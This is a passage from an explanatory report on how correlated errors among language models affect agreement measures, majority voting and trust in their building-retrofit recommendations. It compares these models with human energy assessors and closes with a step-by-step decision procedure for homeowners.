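The first three pairs have the same correctness kappa, although one pair shares nine times as many errors as another. The retrofit models' kappa of −0.015 is therefore not enough to tell whether those models tended to choose the same wrong packages.

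The full version of CAPA uses probabilities instead of only each model's top choice. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and adds up the products. Accuracy becomes the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Their top choices differ, but the products add up to about 0.50, so CAPA counts about half a match instead of a complete disagreement.

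This sum is how often the two models would give the same answer if each sampled one answer from these probabilities. Variation between runs therefore lowers the sum, even when the two models are identical. When a provider does not publish probabilities, researchers can assign the chosen option a probability of 1, which gives the simple version again. On a task with two options, that version equals correctness kappa.

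Unlike selection kappa, CAPA also ignores how often each model uses each option. This suits exams, where option A means something different in every question, but retrofit packages mean the same thing for every house. If two models both tended to recommend package 15, CAPA would count the resulting matches as similarity, whereas selection kappa would subtract most of them as chance agreement.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models' answers on MMLU-Pro and a set of 23 reasoning tasks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group that came from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, and in each of MMLU-Pro's fourteen subjects.

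Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty alone did not account for the rise in similarity. However, hard questions were defined as those that most models failed, which does not separate questions with a tempting wrong option from those with a faulty answer key. The rise was steeper among models with extra training in following instructions, possibly because developers use similar training examples.

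The evidence is mixed on whether a different architecture makes a model's errors more diverse. Goel and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture may not be enough. But among the instruction-trained models they tested, a Falcon model with the usual transformer architecture had a CAPA of 0.17 with Llama 3.1, while a Falcon model with the Mamba architecture had a CAPA of 0.07.

Shared errors can also distort accuracy scores when researchers use a language model to mark other models' answers. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine marking models favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

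### Newer models on law and tutoring

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 four-option questions. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues do not explain how they calculated that figure, so it is hard to compare with Kim and colleagues' 60%. If they compared pairs of models, random guessing would give 33%. If they measured the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two or three models guessing at random would average 63% to 67%.

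The results of a majority vote confirm that the models' errors overlapped. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, but it would have been right on about 98% if the fifteen models had the same average accuracy, about 75%, and their errors were unrelated. The vote was more accurate than eleven of the models but less accurate than the best one.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This is not evidence for their conclusion that the group collectively knows the answers, because if fifteen models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions with four options (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

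Some of the shared failures came from the test. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The models also tended to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above".

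Grouping the models by how often they chose the same option separated them more by ability than by company. Accurate models must agree often because they are often both right, so this grouping does not show that strong models share errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were accurate enough that they had to choose the same option on at least 77% of questions. For the two weakest models, the minimum was 16%.

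A study of tutoring gives clearer evidence that models from 2026 share errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 why pupils had gone wrong in 100 extracts from online mathematics lessons. The models chose from six labels, such as a conceptual gap, a procedural slip or too little information to tell. Each model labelled every extract three times, and the researchers kept the majority label, which reduces the effect of run-to-run variation. Two people created the reference labels by labelling the extracts independently and then settling their disagreements.

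| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| One model and the reference | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the three models and the reference | 0.568 |
| The two people before their discussion | 0.588 |

Models with unrelated errors would agree with each other less than with the reference. In Klein and colleagues' copying example, two models that each copied 56% of the reference labels and otherwise answered independently would have a kappa of about 0.31 with each other (0.56 × 0.56). The actual kappa was about 0.77, so the models differed from the reference in similar ways.

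The models most often erred by diagnosing a conceptual gap. The reference labelled 21 extracts as having too little information, but each model used that label for only nine or ten. In one extract, the recording became unclear before the pupil finished a calculation, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

The reference is uncertain, since the two people initially disagreed on 29 extracts. The models received the same detailed instructions and seventeen worked examples, which probably made their answers more alike. A stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash with maximum reasoning, agreed with the reference no more closely, with a kappa of 0.594.

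### Checking software designs and screening research

Two software engineering studies show that high agreement between models can relate to accuracy in quite different ways. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) used four small open models to check whether programmers had followed their own recorded design decisions, such as how the parts of a program should communicate. For each of 1,317 decisions, the models judged whether the code complied, did not comply or gave too little information to tell. Pairs of models agreed on 83.3% of decisions, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.724.

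The researchers checked the answers for a sample of 305 decisions by hand.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of "too little information" cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 91.1% | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 90.4% | 67% |
| Mistral Nemo | 85.2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 92% |

Here, the two most accurate models gave the most similar answers, and the least accurate model, Llama 3.1, differed most from the rest. This is the reverse of the retrofit study's carbon dioxide result.

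The models did not answer independently. Marco-o1 judged each decision first, and the other three then saw its answer and stated whether they agreed. Qwen3 could have achieved high agreement and accuracy largely by accepting Marco-o1's answers. The people who checked the sample also reviewed the models' answers, which may have influenced their judgments.

The models' errors also overlapped. At least one model was wrong on 92 of the 305 decisions, compared with about 128 expected if the models had been equally accurate but their errors unrelated. This may be because all four models worked from automatically selected extracts of code, so a missing extract could mislead every model. Infrastructure and deployment decisions, which often depend on settings outside the main code, made up 42% of the 92 cases.

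Llama 3.1 was much better than the other models at recognising when the code gave too little information, but it also gave that answer too often. Only 58% of its "too little information" answers were correct.

In the other study, the models agreed closely but performed poorly. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested whether models could read the titles and abstracts of 34,528 papers and decide which were relevant to 24 published reviews. Nine models had an average agreement of 0.864 (Gwet's AC1) and an average accuracy of about 87%. But only 12% of the papers were relevant, so rejecting every paper would have been 88% accurate. The models missed about half of the relevant papers.

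DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus had the highest agreement of any pair (AC1 = 0.938), but they missed 53% and 48% of the relevant papers, respectively. Because so few papers were relevant, AC1 mostly reflects agreement about which papers to reject.

Huotala and colleagues also tried to improve the instructions by rewriting the selection criteria for seven reviews on which the models had disagreed or done poorly. They tested eight newer models on 448 papers. Average AC1 on the individual criteria rose from 0.847 to 0.866. The share of relevant papers that the models found rose from 12% to 17%, but the correlation between their decisions and the correct ones barely changed (0.12 before and 0.11 after).

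Splitting a criterion can raise agreement without improving judgment. One original criterion combined several conditions, including whether a paper was in English, and had an AC1 of 0.475. When the researchers made language a separate criterion, the models agreed on it completely. AC1 was 0.416 on the harder question that remained, which was about how a paper discussed prototypes.

### Why the retrofit study found something different

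Several differences between the retrofit study and the multiple-choice studies could explain their opposite results. Researchers have tested only some of them.

| Difference | Retrofit study | Multiple-choice studies | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Correctness kappa | Matching wrong answers; CAPA | Tested: the rise with accuracy also appears with correctness kappa |
| Number of options | Ten categories | Three to ten on the main tests | Compared across tests, but not varied alone |
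| Accuracy gap | Strong and weak models in one group | Similar models grouped together, or accuracy in a regression | Partly tested |
| Task | Estimating savings for a described home | Answering exam questions | Not tested |
| Models | Six, from early 2025 or before | 71 to 349, also from early 2025 or before | Shared errors found in newer models; trend not retested |

The choice of measure does not fully explain why more accurate models are more similar. Goel and colleagues repeated their analysis with correctness kappa, and similarity still rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found similar results when they measured overall agreement.

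The number of options does not explain much either. A longer list makes accidental matches less common, but models can still prefer the same wrong option. Applying the kappa formula to Kim and colleagues' rates gives similar values of 0.40 for HELM, where questions have four options, and 0.34 for Hugging Face, where most have ten. The leaderboards also differ in their models and questions, so a proper test would vary only the number of options.

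The difference in accuracy between the compared models is a more promising explanation. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while the retrofit study compared each accurate model with a group that included much weaker ones. Unequal accuracy limits how high correctness kappa can be, and Kim and colleagues found in a regression that a strong and a weak model share fewer wrong answers than two strong models do.

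In the retrofit study's preprint, the pair of models with the highest correctness agreement was ChatGPT o1 and Grok 3, both less accurate than average. If the gap were the whole explanation, the study's two strongest models on carbon dioxide, ChatGPT o3 and Gemini 2.0, should have agreed closely with each other. This single comparison among a few models is weak evidence against a trend found across hundreds.

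The type of task may account for the rest. An exam question often tests a fact or a common misconception, which models can learn from similar training data. The retrofit models had to make their own assumptions about each home, which gave them more ways to differ. Correctness kappa was positive on payback, where they may have shared a faulty rule. The tutoring models' shared preference for one diagnosis fits the same explanation. Researchers would need to give the same models both kinds of task to test it.

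It is also unclear whether newer models' errors still become more similar as accuracy rises. The law and tutoring studies found shared errors in models from late 2025 and 2026, but they did not measure how error similarity changes with accuracy. The tutoring study could not have done so, because its three models were about equally accurate. The law study's fifteen models vary widely in accuracy, so calculating CAPA from their existing answers would be a useful first test.

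## What agreement and disagreement say about trusting the advice

An owner who asks several models for advice cannot assume that agreed advice is correct or that conflicting advice is worthless, because both conclusions depend on premises that may be false.

### Trusting advice because the models agree

The argument from agreement has three premises:

1. The models recommend the same package.
2. Each model is right fairly often.
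3. When models are wrong, they rarely choose the same wrong package.

The conclusion is that the shared recommendation is probably the best package. Of the three premises, an owner can observe only that the recommendations match. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability using evidence, shows how much the conclusion depends on the other two. Two models can agree because both are right or because both chose the same wrong package, so the chance that an agreed answer is right is the share of agreements in which both are right.

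Suppose that two models choose from ten options, each is right about half of the houses, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right about 25% of houses and both are wrong about another 25%. If they spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong options, they share an error in one joint failure out of nine, or 2.8% of all houses. The chance that an agreed answer is right is then

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.028) = 0.90

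Real models share errors more often than the models in this example. On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. At that rate, the models in the example would share an error on 15% of houses, and the chance that an answer they agree on is right would fall to 0.25 / 0.40, or about 62%.

| Accuracy of each model | Agreed answer is right, errors spread evenly | Agreed answer is right, 60% of joint failures shared |
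|---|---|---|
| 11% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 80% | 43% |
| 50% | 90% | 62% |
| 80% | 99% | 96% |

The 60% rate comes from questions with four options. At the Hugging Face leaderboard's rate of 42%, an answer that two models agree on would be right about 70% of the time if each model is 50% accurate. The retrofit study does not report this rate for its models.

At 11% accuracy, the average for payback in the retrofit study, agreement makes the advice less credible. One model's recommendation has an 11% chance of being right, but a recommendation shared by two such models has only a 2.5% chance. The reason is clearer in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If each model has accuracy p and the two share an error in a proportion s of joint failures, then

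odds after agreement = (p / (1 − p))² / s

This is higher than a single model's odds, p / (1 − p), only if those odds are greater than s. When s is 0.6, agreement raises confidence only if each model is right more than 37.5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. On payback, the retrofit models tended to be right about the same homes. On average, two models were both right for about 3% of homes and both wrong for 81%. Using those figures raises the 2.5% to about 6%, which is still lower than the 11% for one model alone.

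Agreement is also weak evidence if the models would have recommended the same package for any house. If two models always recommend package 15, their agreement doesn't change the probability that it is best for a particular house. Some of the retrofit models did give the same answer for all 400 homes. Agreement is stronger evidence when both models recommend a package they rarely choose for other houses.

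### Rejecting advice because the models disagree

The argument from disagreement also has three premises:

1. The models recommend different packages.
2. Only one package is right, so at least one model is wrong.
3. The owner cannot tell which model is wrong.

The conclusion is that none of the models can be trusted.

If only one package is right, disagreement does set a minimum on the models' errors. If two models disagree on a proportion d of houses, their error rates must add up to at least d, so

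average error rate ≥ d / 2

Two models that disagree on 30 of 100 houses must have made at least 30 errors between them, an average error rate of at least 15%. Calculating this minimum doesn't require a reference ranking, but the minimum doesn't show which model made the errors. One model may have made all 30, or each may have made 15.

When more than two models recommend a package, only those that chose the same one can all be right. Models A, B and C recommended three different packages for the owner's house, so at least two of them did not recommend the best one.

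The advice can still be useful when models disagree. In the earlier example of two models with 50% accuracy and ten options, each model has a 35% chance of being right when they disagree if errors are spread evenly, or 42% if the models choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. A random guess has a 10% chance. The best package is one of the two recommended in 69% of disagreements under the first assumption and 83% under the second, so an owner who can compare two packages carefully has a much easier problem than one who must compare ten.

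Test results can also help an owner decide which model to believe when two disagree. If one model is 80% accurate and the other 50%, and their errors are unrelated and evenly spread, the stronger model is right in 68% of their disagreements and the weaker one in 17%.

Disagreement may be harmless if several packages are acceptable. Models that recommend different packages may still agree on part of the work. Packages 10, 13 and 15 all include a heat pump, air sealing and ceiling insulation. They differ in whether the heat pump draws heat from the air or the ground, and in whether electric appliances replace gas ones, so the owner has two specific questions to settle. The models could all be wrong about the insulation, but that is easier to check than a whole package.

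### When one model differs from the rest

A model that often disagrees with the others may be the best or the worst of the group. In the retrofit study, Gemini 2.0 had the best Top-1 result on carbon dioxide and the worst on payback.

Leave-one-out kappa cannot distinguish these cases. When it measures selection agreement, it uses no reference answers, so it contains no information about which models are right. When it measures correctness agreement, it stays the same if a researcher swaps every "right" and "wrong" in the results, because each pair of models still matches on the same houses and chance agreement does not change. Five models with 20% accuracy and an outlier with 80% can therefore produce the same leave-one-out values as five models with 80% accuracy and an outlier with 20%. A researcher who has the reference answers should look at each model's accuracy instead.

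Asking another model to settle the dispute can make matters worse. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because they shared some of its errors. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge was wrong. An owner who uses a familiar chatbot as the judge may therefore reject the best advice because it differs from the chatbot's own.

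### When voting helps

Taking a vote seems to avoid having to choose a model. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives the standard version, for M independent voters who each have probability p of making the correct choice between two options. The chance that a majority is correct is

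P = Σ C(M, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ

where the sum covers every k larger than M/2, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are correct. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, P approaches 0.

| Accuracy of each voter | One voter | Majority of three | Majority of fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 79% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 21% |

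With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, because the wrong votes may be split. The next table shows how often the most popular answer is right when three equally accurate models choose among ten options. It assumes that the models fail independently on each house and that ties are broken at random.

| Accuracy of each model | Vote is right, errors spread evenly | Vote is right, 60% of joint failures shared |
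|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11% | 7% |
| 40% | 48% | 41% |
| 60% | 73% | 69% |

Voting can therefore help even when each model is usually wrong. However, shared errors remove most of the benefit when each model is 40% accurate, and they make the vote less accurate than a single model when each is 11% accurate.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* describes a case in which voting improved accuracy. Three classifiers identified types of speaker in recordings of council meetings with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate. All three used the same underlying model but with different examples or lengths of recording, and between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it. If their errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, a much larger gain.

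The benefit of majority voting disappeared almost completely in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which tested trading recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A majority of three independent models with the same average accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters. The paper proves that, for three equally accurate voters who are each right more than half the time, majority accuracy falls steadily from Condorcet's value for independent voters to the accuracy of one voter as the correlation of their errors rises from 0 to 1. The proof assumes a particular pattern of correlation, and the paper did not test whether its data fit that pattern.

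Adding more models does not solve this problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) mathematically analyses a group of models that are all affected by a common source of difficulty. If each model is 75% accurate and their underlying correlation is 0.5, the majority vote would still be wrong in 17% of cases, however many models voted.

Voting also adds little accuracy when one model is already strong. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and needed three times as many model runs. When the models debated, they never did better than the strongest participant. In the test of Colombian law described earlier, a vote of fifteen models was less accurate than the best single model.

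### Weighting votes by tested accuracy

A simple majority vote gives the weakest model as much influence as the strongest. Suppose that a decision has two options, one model is 90% accurate, two others are 60% accurate, and their errors are independent. The majority is right only 79% of the time, so the owner would do better to follow the strongest model.

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) describes optimal voting weights based on each voter's competence as a classical result. For m options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight is

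log((m − 1) p / (1 − p))

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the model names an option when that option is best, divided by the probability that the model names it when another option is best. With two options, the 90% model has a weight of 2.20 and each 60% model has a weight of 0.41. Six of the weaker models would have to agree to outvote the stronger one.

For carbon dioxide at Top-1 with ten categories, Gemini 2.0 would have a weight of 2.38 and Grok 3 a weight of 1.13. Gemini could therefore narrowly outvote two models with Grok's weight that agreed on a different package. On payback, Gemini's weight would be negative because it was right less often than a random guess. A model's weight for each goal therefore has to come from tests of that goal, and errors in the payback reference make Gemini's payback weight unreliable.

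Weighting works best when the models differ greatly in accuracy and researchers have tested them on many similar cases, but it does not fix shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared ways to combine nine language models' judgments. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a majority vote was 72.0% accurate, 22 points below Condorcet's prediction for independent voters. Weighting by tested accuracy raised this to 72.2%. A method that estimates reliability from the judges' answers alone lowered it to 70.7%, since it can count agreement on a shared error as evidence of reliability. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and Condorcet's prediction.

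Researchers can also run one model several times and choose its most common answer. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* cites earlier work in which this reliably improved a single model's performance. This method can reduce the effect of random variation between runs, but it cannot correct an error that the model makes every time.

### The case for ensembles and human review

*Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* is more hopeful about disagreement. It suggests that combining several models, or combining models with human judgment, could reduce inconsistency while preserving the strengths of the accurate models. It recommends using models to produce a set of plausible retrofits. Experts would then check these for feasibility and cost, and keep control of the final investment decision.

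The carbon dioxide results give some support to using a shortlist. The average model named the best category for only 40% of homes, but if the six models' successes were independent, at least one model would name it for at least 95% of homes. Six independent random guesses would include it 47% of the time. The study's near-zero correctness kappa is consistent with independence but does not prove it for all six models together. Low agreement is useful here because each model can add a good option that the others missed.

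The same argument fails for payback. With an average accuracy of 11%, six models would together suggest the best category for about 50% of homes if their answers were independent, hardly more than six random guesses would. The actual share was probably lower, because the models tended to succeed on the same homes. A reviewer who considered only the models' suggestions could easily miss the best package.

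A majority vote is a weaker proposal than a shortlist. The researchers did not test voting, and it could discard the strengths they hope to preserve. The other models would outvote the most accurate one whenever it differed from them, and if most models chose the cheapest package and ignored savings, that mistake would become the group's recommendation.

Human review can correct such mistakes if the reviewer checks the savings independently, but an expert who sees the models' answers first may just accept them. Chen and colleagues found that four chatbots were good at identifying obstacles to retrofits but less reliable at ranking them, which the researchers attribute to the chatbots' lack of practical knowledge. This provides some support for having people do the ranking. Neither study shows how much expert review would improve the final decision, and experts also disagree with each other.

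### How much human assessors disagree

The best evidence comes from studies that sent several assessors to the same homes. For the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Green Deal Assessment Mystery Shopping Research* (2014), British households posed as ordinary customers of the Green Deal, a loan scheme for energy improvements, and each booked four assessments. The researchers obtained complete results for 29 homes and sent a fifth assessor to each as a reference.

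*Reliance on compliance* (Jenkins, Simpson and Peacock, 2015) reports that no home received the same list of recommendations from all five assessors. For one home, one assessor recommended a single measure and another recommended ten. The highest and lowest energy ratings for each home differed by an average of 11.1 points, on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 100. Even measurements of floor area differed by an average of 13.7%.

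Some of the variation arose because assessors had different ideas of what a recommendation is. Some listed every possible measure and left the choice to the householder, while others left out anything the householder seemed unlikely to want. Their lists could therefore differ even if they agreed about the building.

Assessors agreed more when they had something definite to inspect. At least four of the five recommended loft insulation in seven homes, which would have had a less than 1% chance of happening if they had made recommendations at random. At least four recommended floor insulation in four homes, which would have had a 28% chance. Assessors can inspect loft insulation and follow a rule about its thickness, but the data contained no comparable observation for floors.

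In three homes, the reference assessor's estimate of heating costs was closer to an outlying estimate than to the assessors' consensus. But assessors also disagreed in three homes about whether there was a room thermostat, and the reference assessor agreed with the majority each time. Jenkins and colleagues caution that the reference assessment was not necessarily the most accurate, so these cases do not show how often the majority was right.

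The *Home Energy Rating Variability Study* (2018) found similar variation in ratings of new American homes. Six regional energy efficiency organisations hired four to six certified raters for each of eleven homes, without telling them about each other's visits. The highest and lowest ratings for a home differed by about 13 points on average, where one point represents roughly 1% of a reference home's energy use. One home in Denver received ratings from 67 to 99. The raters had the same plans and specifications, so missing documents do not explain the differences.

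These samples are small, but *Quantifying the Measurement Error on England and Wales EPC Ratings* (2019) analysed 1.6 million homes with two energy certificates each. Only 48% got the same A to G band both times, while 33% moved up and 19% moved down. Some homes had improved between assessments, so the researchers tried to separate those improvements from error. They estimated a typical error of 8.0 points for a home rated 35 and 2.4 points for one rated 85. Ratings are therefore least certain for inefficient homes, which often have the most to gain from a retrofit.

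### How well calculations match real homes

Assessors who run the same simulation with the same inputs will get the same result, but it may still be wrong. *EPC Accuracy Research Project* (Few, Godoy Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared the calculations behind British energy certificates with smart-meter readings. The calculations overestimated energy use in gas-heated homes by 16.0% on average. Updating the method and accounting for the actual weather, occupants and later improvements reduced the gap to 10.9%. Electrically heated homes used about 31% less energy than predicted.

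For retrofit rankings, the direction of the errors matters more than their average. Few and colleagues found that older, poorly insulated homes lost less heat than calculated, while new homes lost more. A method with this error would probably overstate the savings from insulating an old house and so rank insulation too high. The British calculation is much simpler than EnergyPlus, which the retrofit study used for its reference, so the percentages do not apply to EnergyPlus. The findings still show why a ranking from any simulation needs checking against measured energy use.

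The choice of tool and inputs can also affect predicted savings. *From comparison to integration* (2026) compares five retrofit proposals for one building in Philadelphia, two from energy service companies and three from simulation tools. Predicted electricity savings ranged from 5% to 40%, and yearly cost savings from $22,495 to $55,383. The proposals differed in their improvements as well as their calculations, so the tools account for only part of this range. A simple tool needed less data than more advanced ones and gave comparable results, which suggests that an owner does not always need to pay for the most detailed simulation.

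### A benchmark based on auditors' recommendations

*Retrieval over Reasoning* (Curcio, 2026), a newer test of language models, used 10,422 energy audits from New York City, where a law requires audits of large buildings. Eight models tried to predict the set of measures that each building's auditors had recommended, sorted into nineteen categories. The auditors' recommendations served as the reference answers, so uncertainty about human assessments affects how to read the results.

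Because a building can have several correct measures, the benchmark uses an F1 score instead of Top-k accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's recommendations that the auditor also made, with recall, the share of the auditor's recommendations that the model also made. For example, if an auditor recommends four measures and a model recommends eight, including three of the auditor's, precision is 3/8, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.50. Curcio calculated the scores by pooling the recommendations for all buildings.

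The models recommended too many measures, so they had high recall but low precision. Showing them audits of similar buildings raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.20 for every model, mainly by improving precision. Asking them to reason explicitly changed F1 by only −0.018 to +0.010 and cost up to 8.4 times as much. With similar audits, an open model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.511, comparable to a leading model that cost about ten times as much. A conventional prediction model based on decision trees scored 0.571.

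These scores measure agreement with auditors, not energy saved. Past audits may help a model imitate local auditors' habits, including their mistakes. A recommendation the auditor didn't make counts as an error even if it would have worked well.

It is also unclear what score a second auditor would achieve. In the British study, five assessors of one home made fifteen recommendations covering seven different measures. Comparing every pair of assessors gives a pooled F1 of about 0.43. This is only a rough comparison, because one house with a different list of measures can't set a standard for large buildings in New York, but it shows that a score near 0.5 could reflect disagreement among experts as well as poor advice from a model. Sending several auditors to a sample of the benchmark's buildings would help separate the two.

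### A procedure for one decision

The steps below use agreement to decide what to check, not as a substitute for checking. They continue the example of the owner whose three models recommend packages 13, 10 and 15.

1. **Ask one clear question several times.** The owner should state a single goal, such as the largest reduction in carbon dioxide, and give every model the same facts and package list in five separate conversations. If a model's answers are split, the owner should keep both packages for comparison instead of treating one run as the model's opinion.

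2. **Check that the answer depends on the house.** The owner can change a fact that ought to matter, such as replacing the thinly insulated attic with a well-insulated one, and ask again. One unchanged answer proves little, because the same package may be best for both houses. But if a model recommends the same package for several very different houses, its agreement with other models deserves little weight.

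3. **Compare the models and list what they disagree about.** Tests on similar houses, if available, show which models deserve more weight. Without such tests, the owner should keep each model's usual recommendation on the shortlist, even if only one model supports it. The owner should also add a cheap option that no model chose, such as package 16, in case the models share a mistake.

4. **Calculate how much the choice matters.** Packages 13 and 15 differ only in the heat pump. Suppose that the house needs 12,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, and that the air-source pump delivers 3.5 units of heat per unit of electricity and the ground-source pump 4.5. Package 15 then uses about 760 fewer kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. At $0.17 per kilowatt-hour and 0.35 kilograms of carbon dioxide, it saves about $130 and 0.27 tonnes a year. It costs about $3,700 more, so the extra cost takes roughly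 28 years to recover. If the house needs twice as much heat, it takes 14.

5. **Test the assumptions that could change the decision.** The owner should repeat the calculation with high and low values for heat demand, energy prices and installation costs. If the same package is best each time, a more detailed study is unlikely to change the choice. If two packages remain close, either may be acceptable, and the owner can choose by disruption, comfort or local installers' experience.

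6. **Pay for a simulation or assessment when a mistake would be expensive.** Suppose that an assessment costs $400 and has a one-in-four chance of preventing a $3,700 mistake. It is worth about $925 on average, more than it costs. The owner should ask the assessor for the floor area, insulation levels, thermostat setting and energy prices behind the result, and compare the predicted energy use before the retrofit with past bills. If the two differ greatly, the assessor should correct the inputs before the owner relies on the predicted savings.
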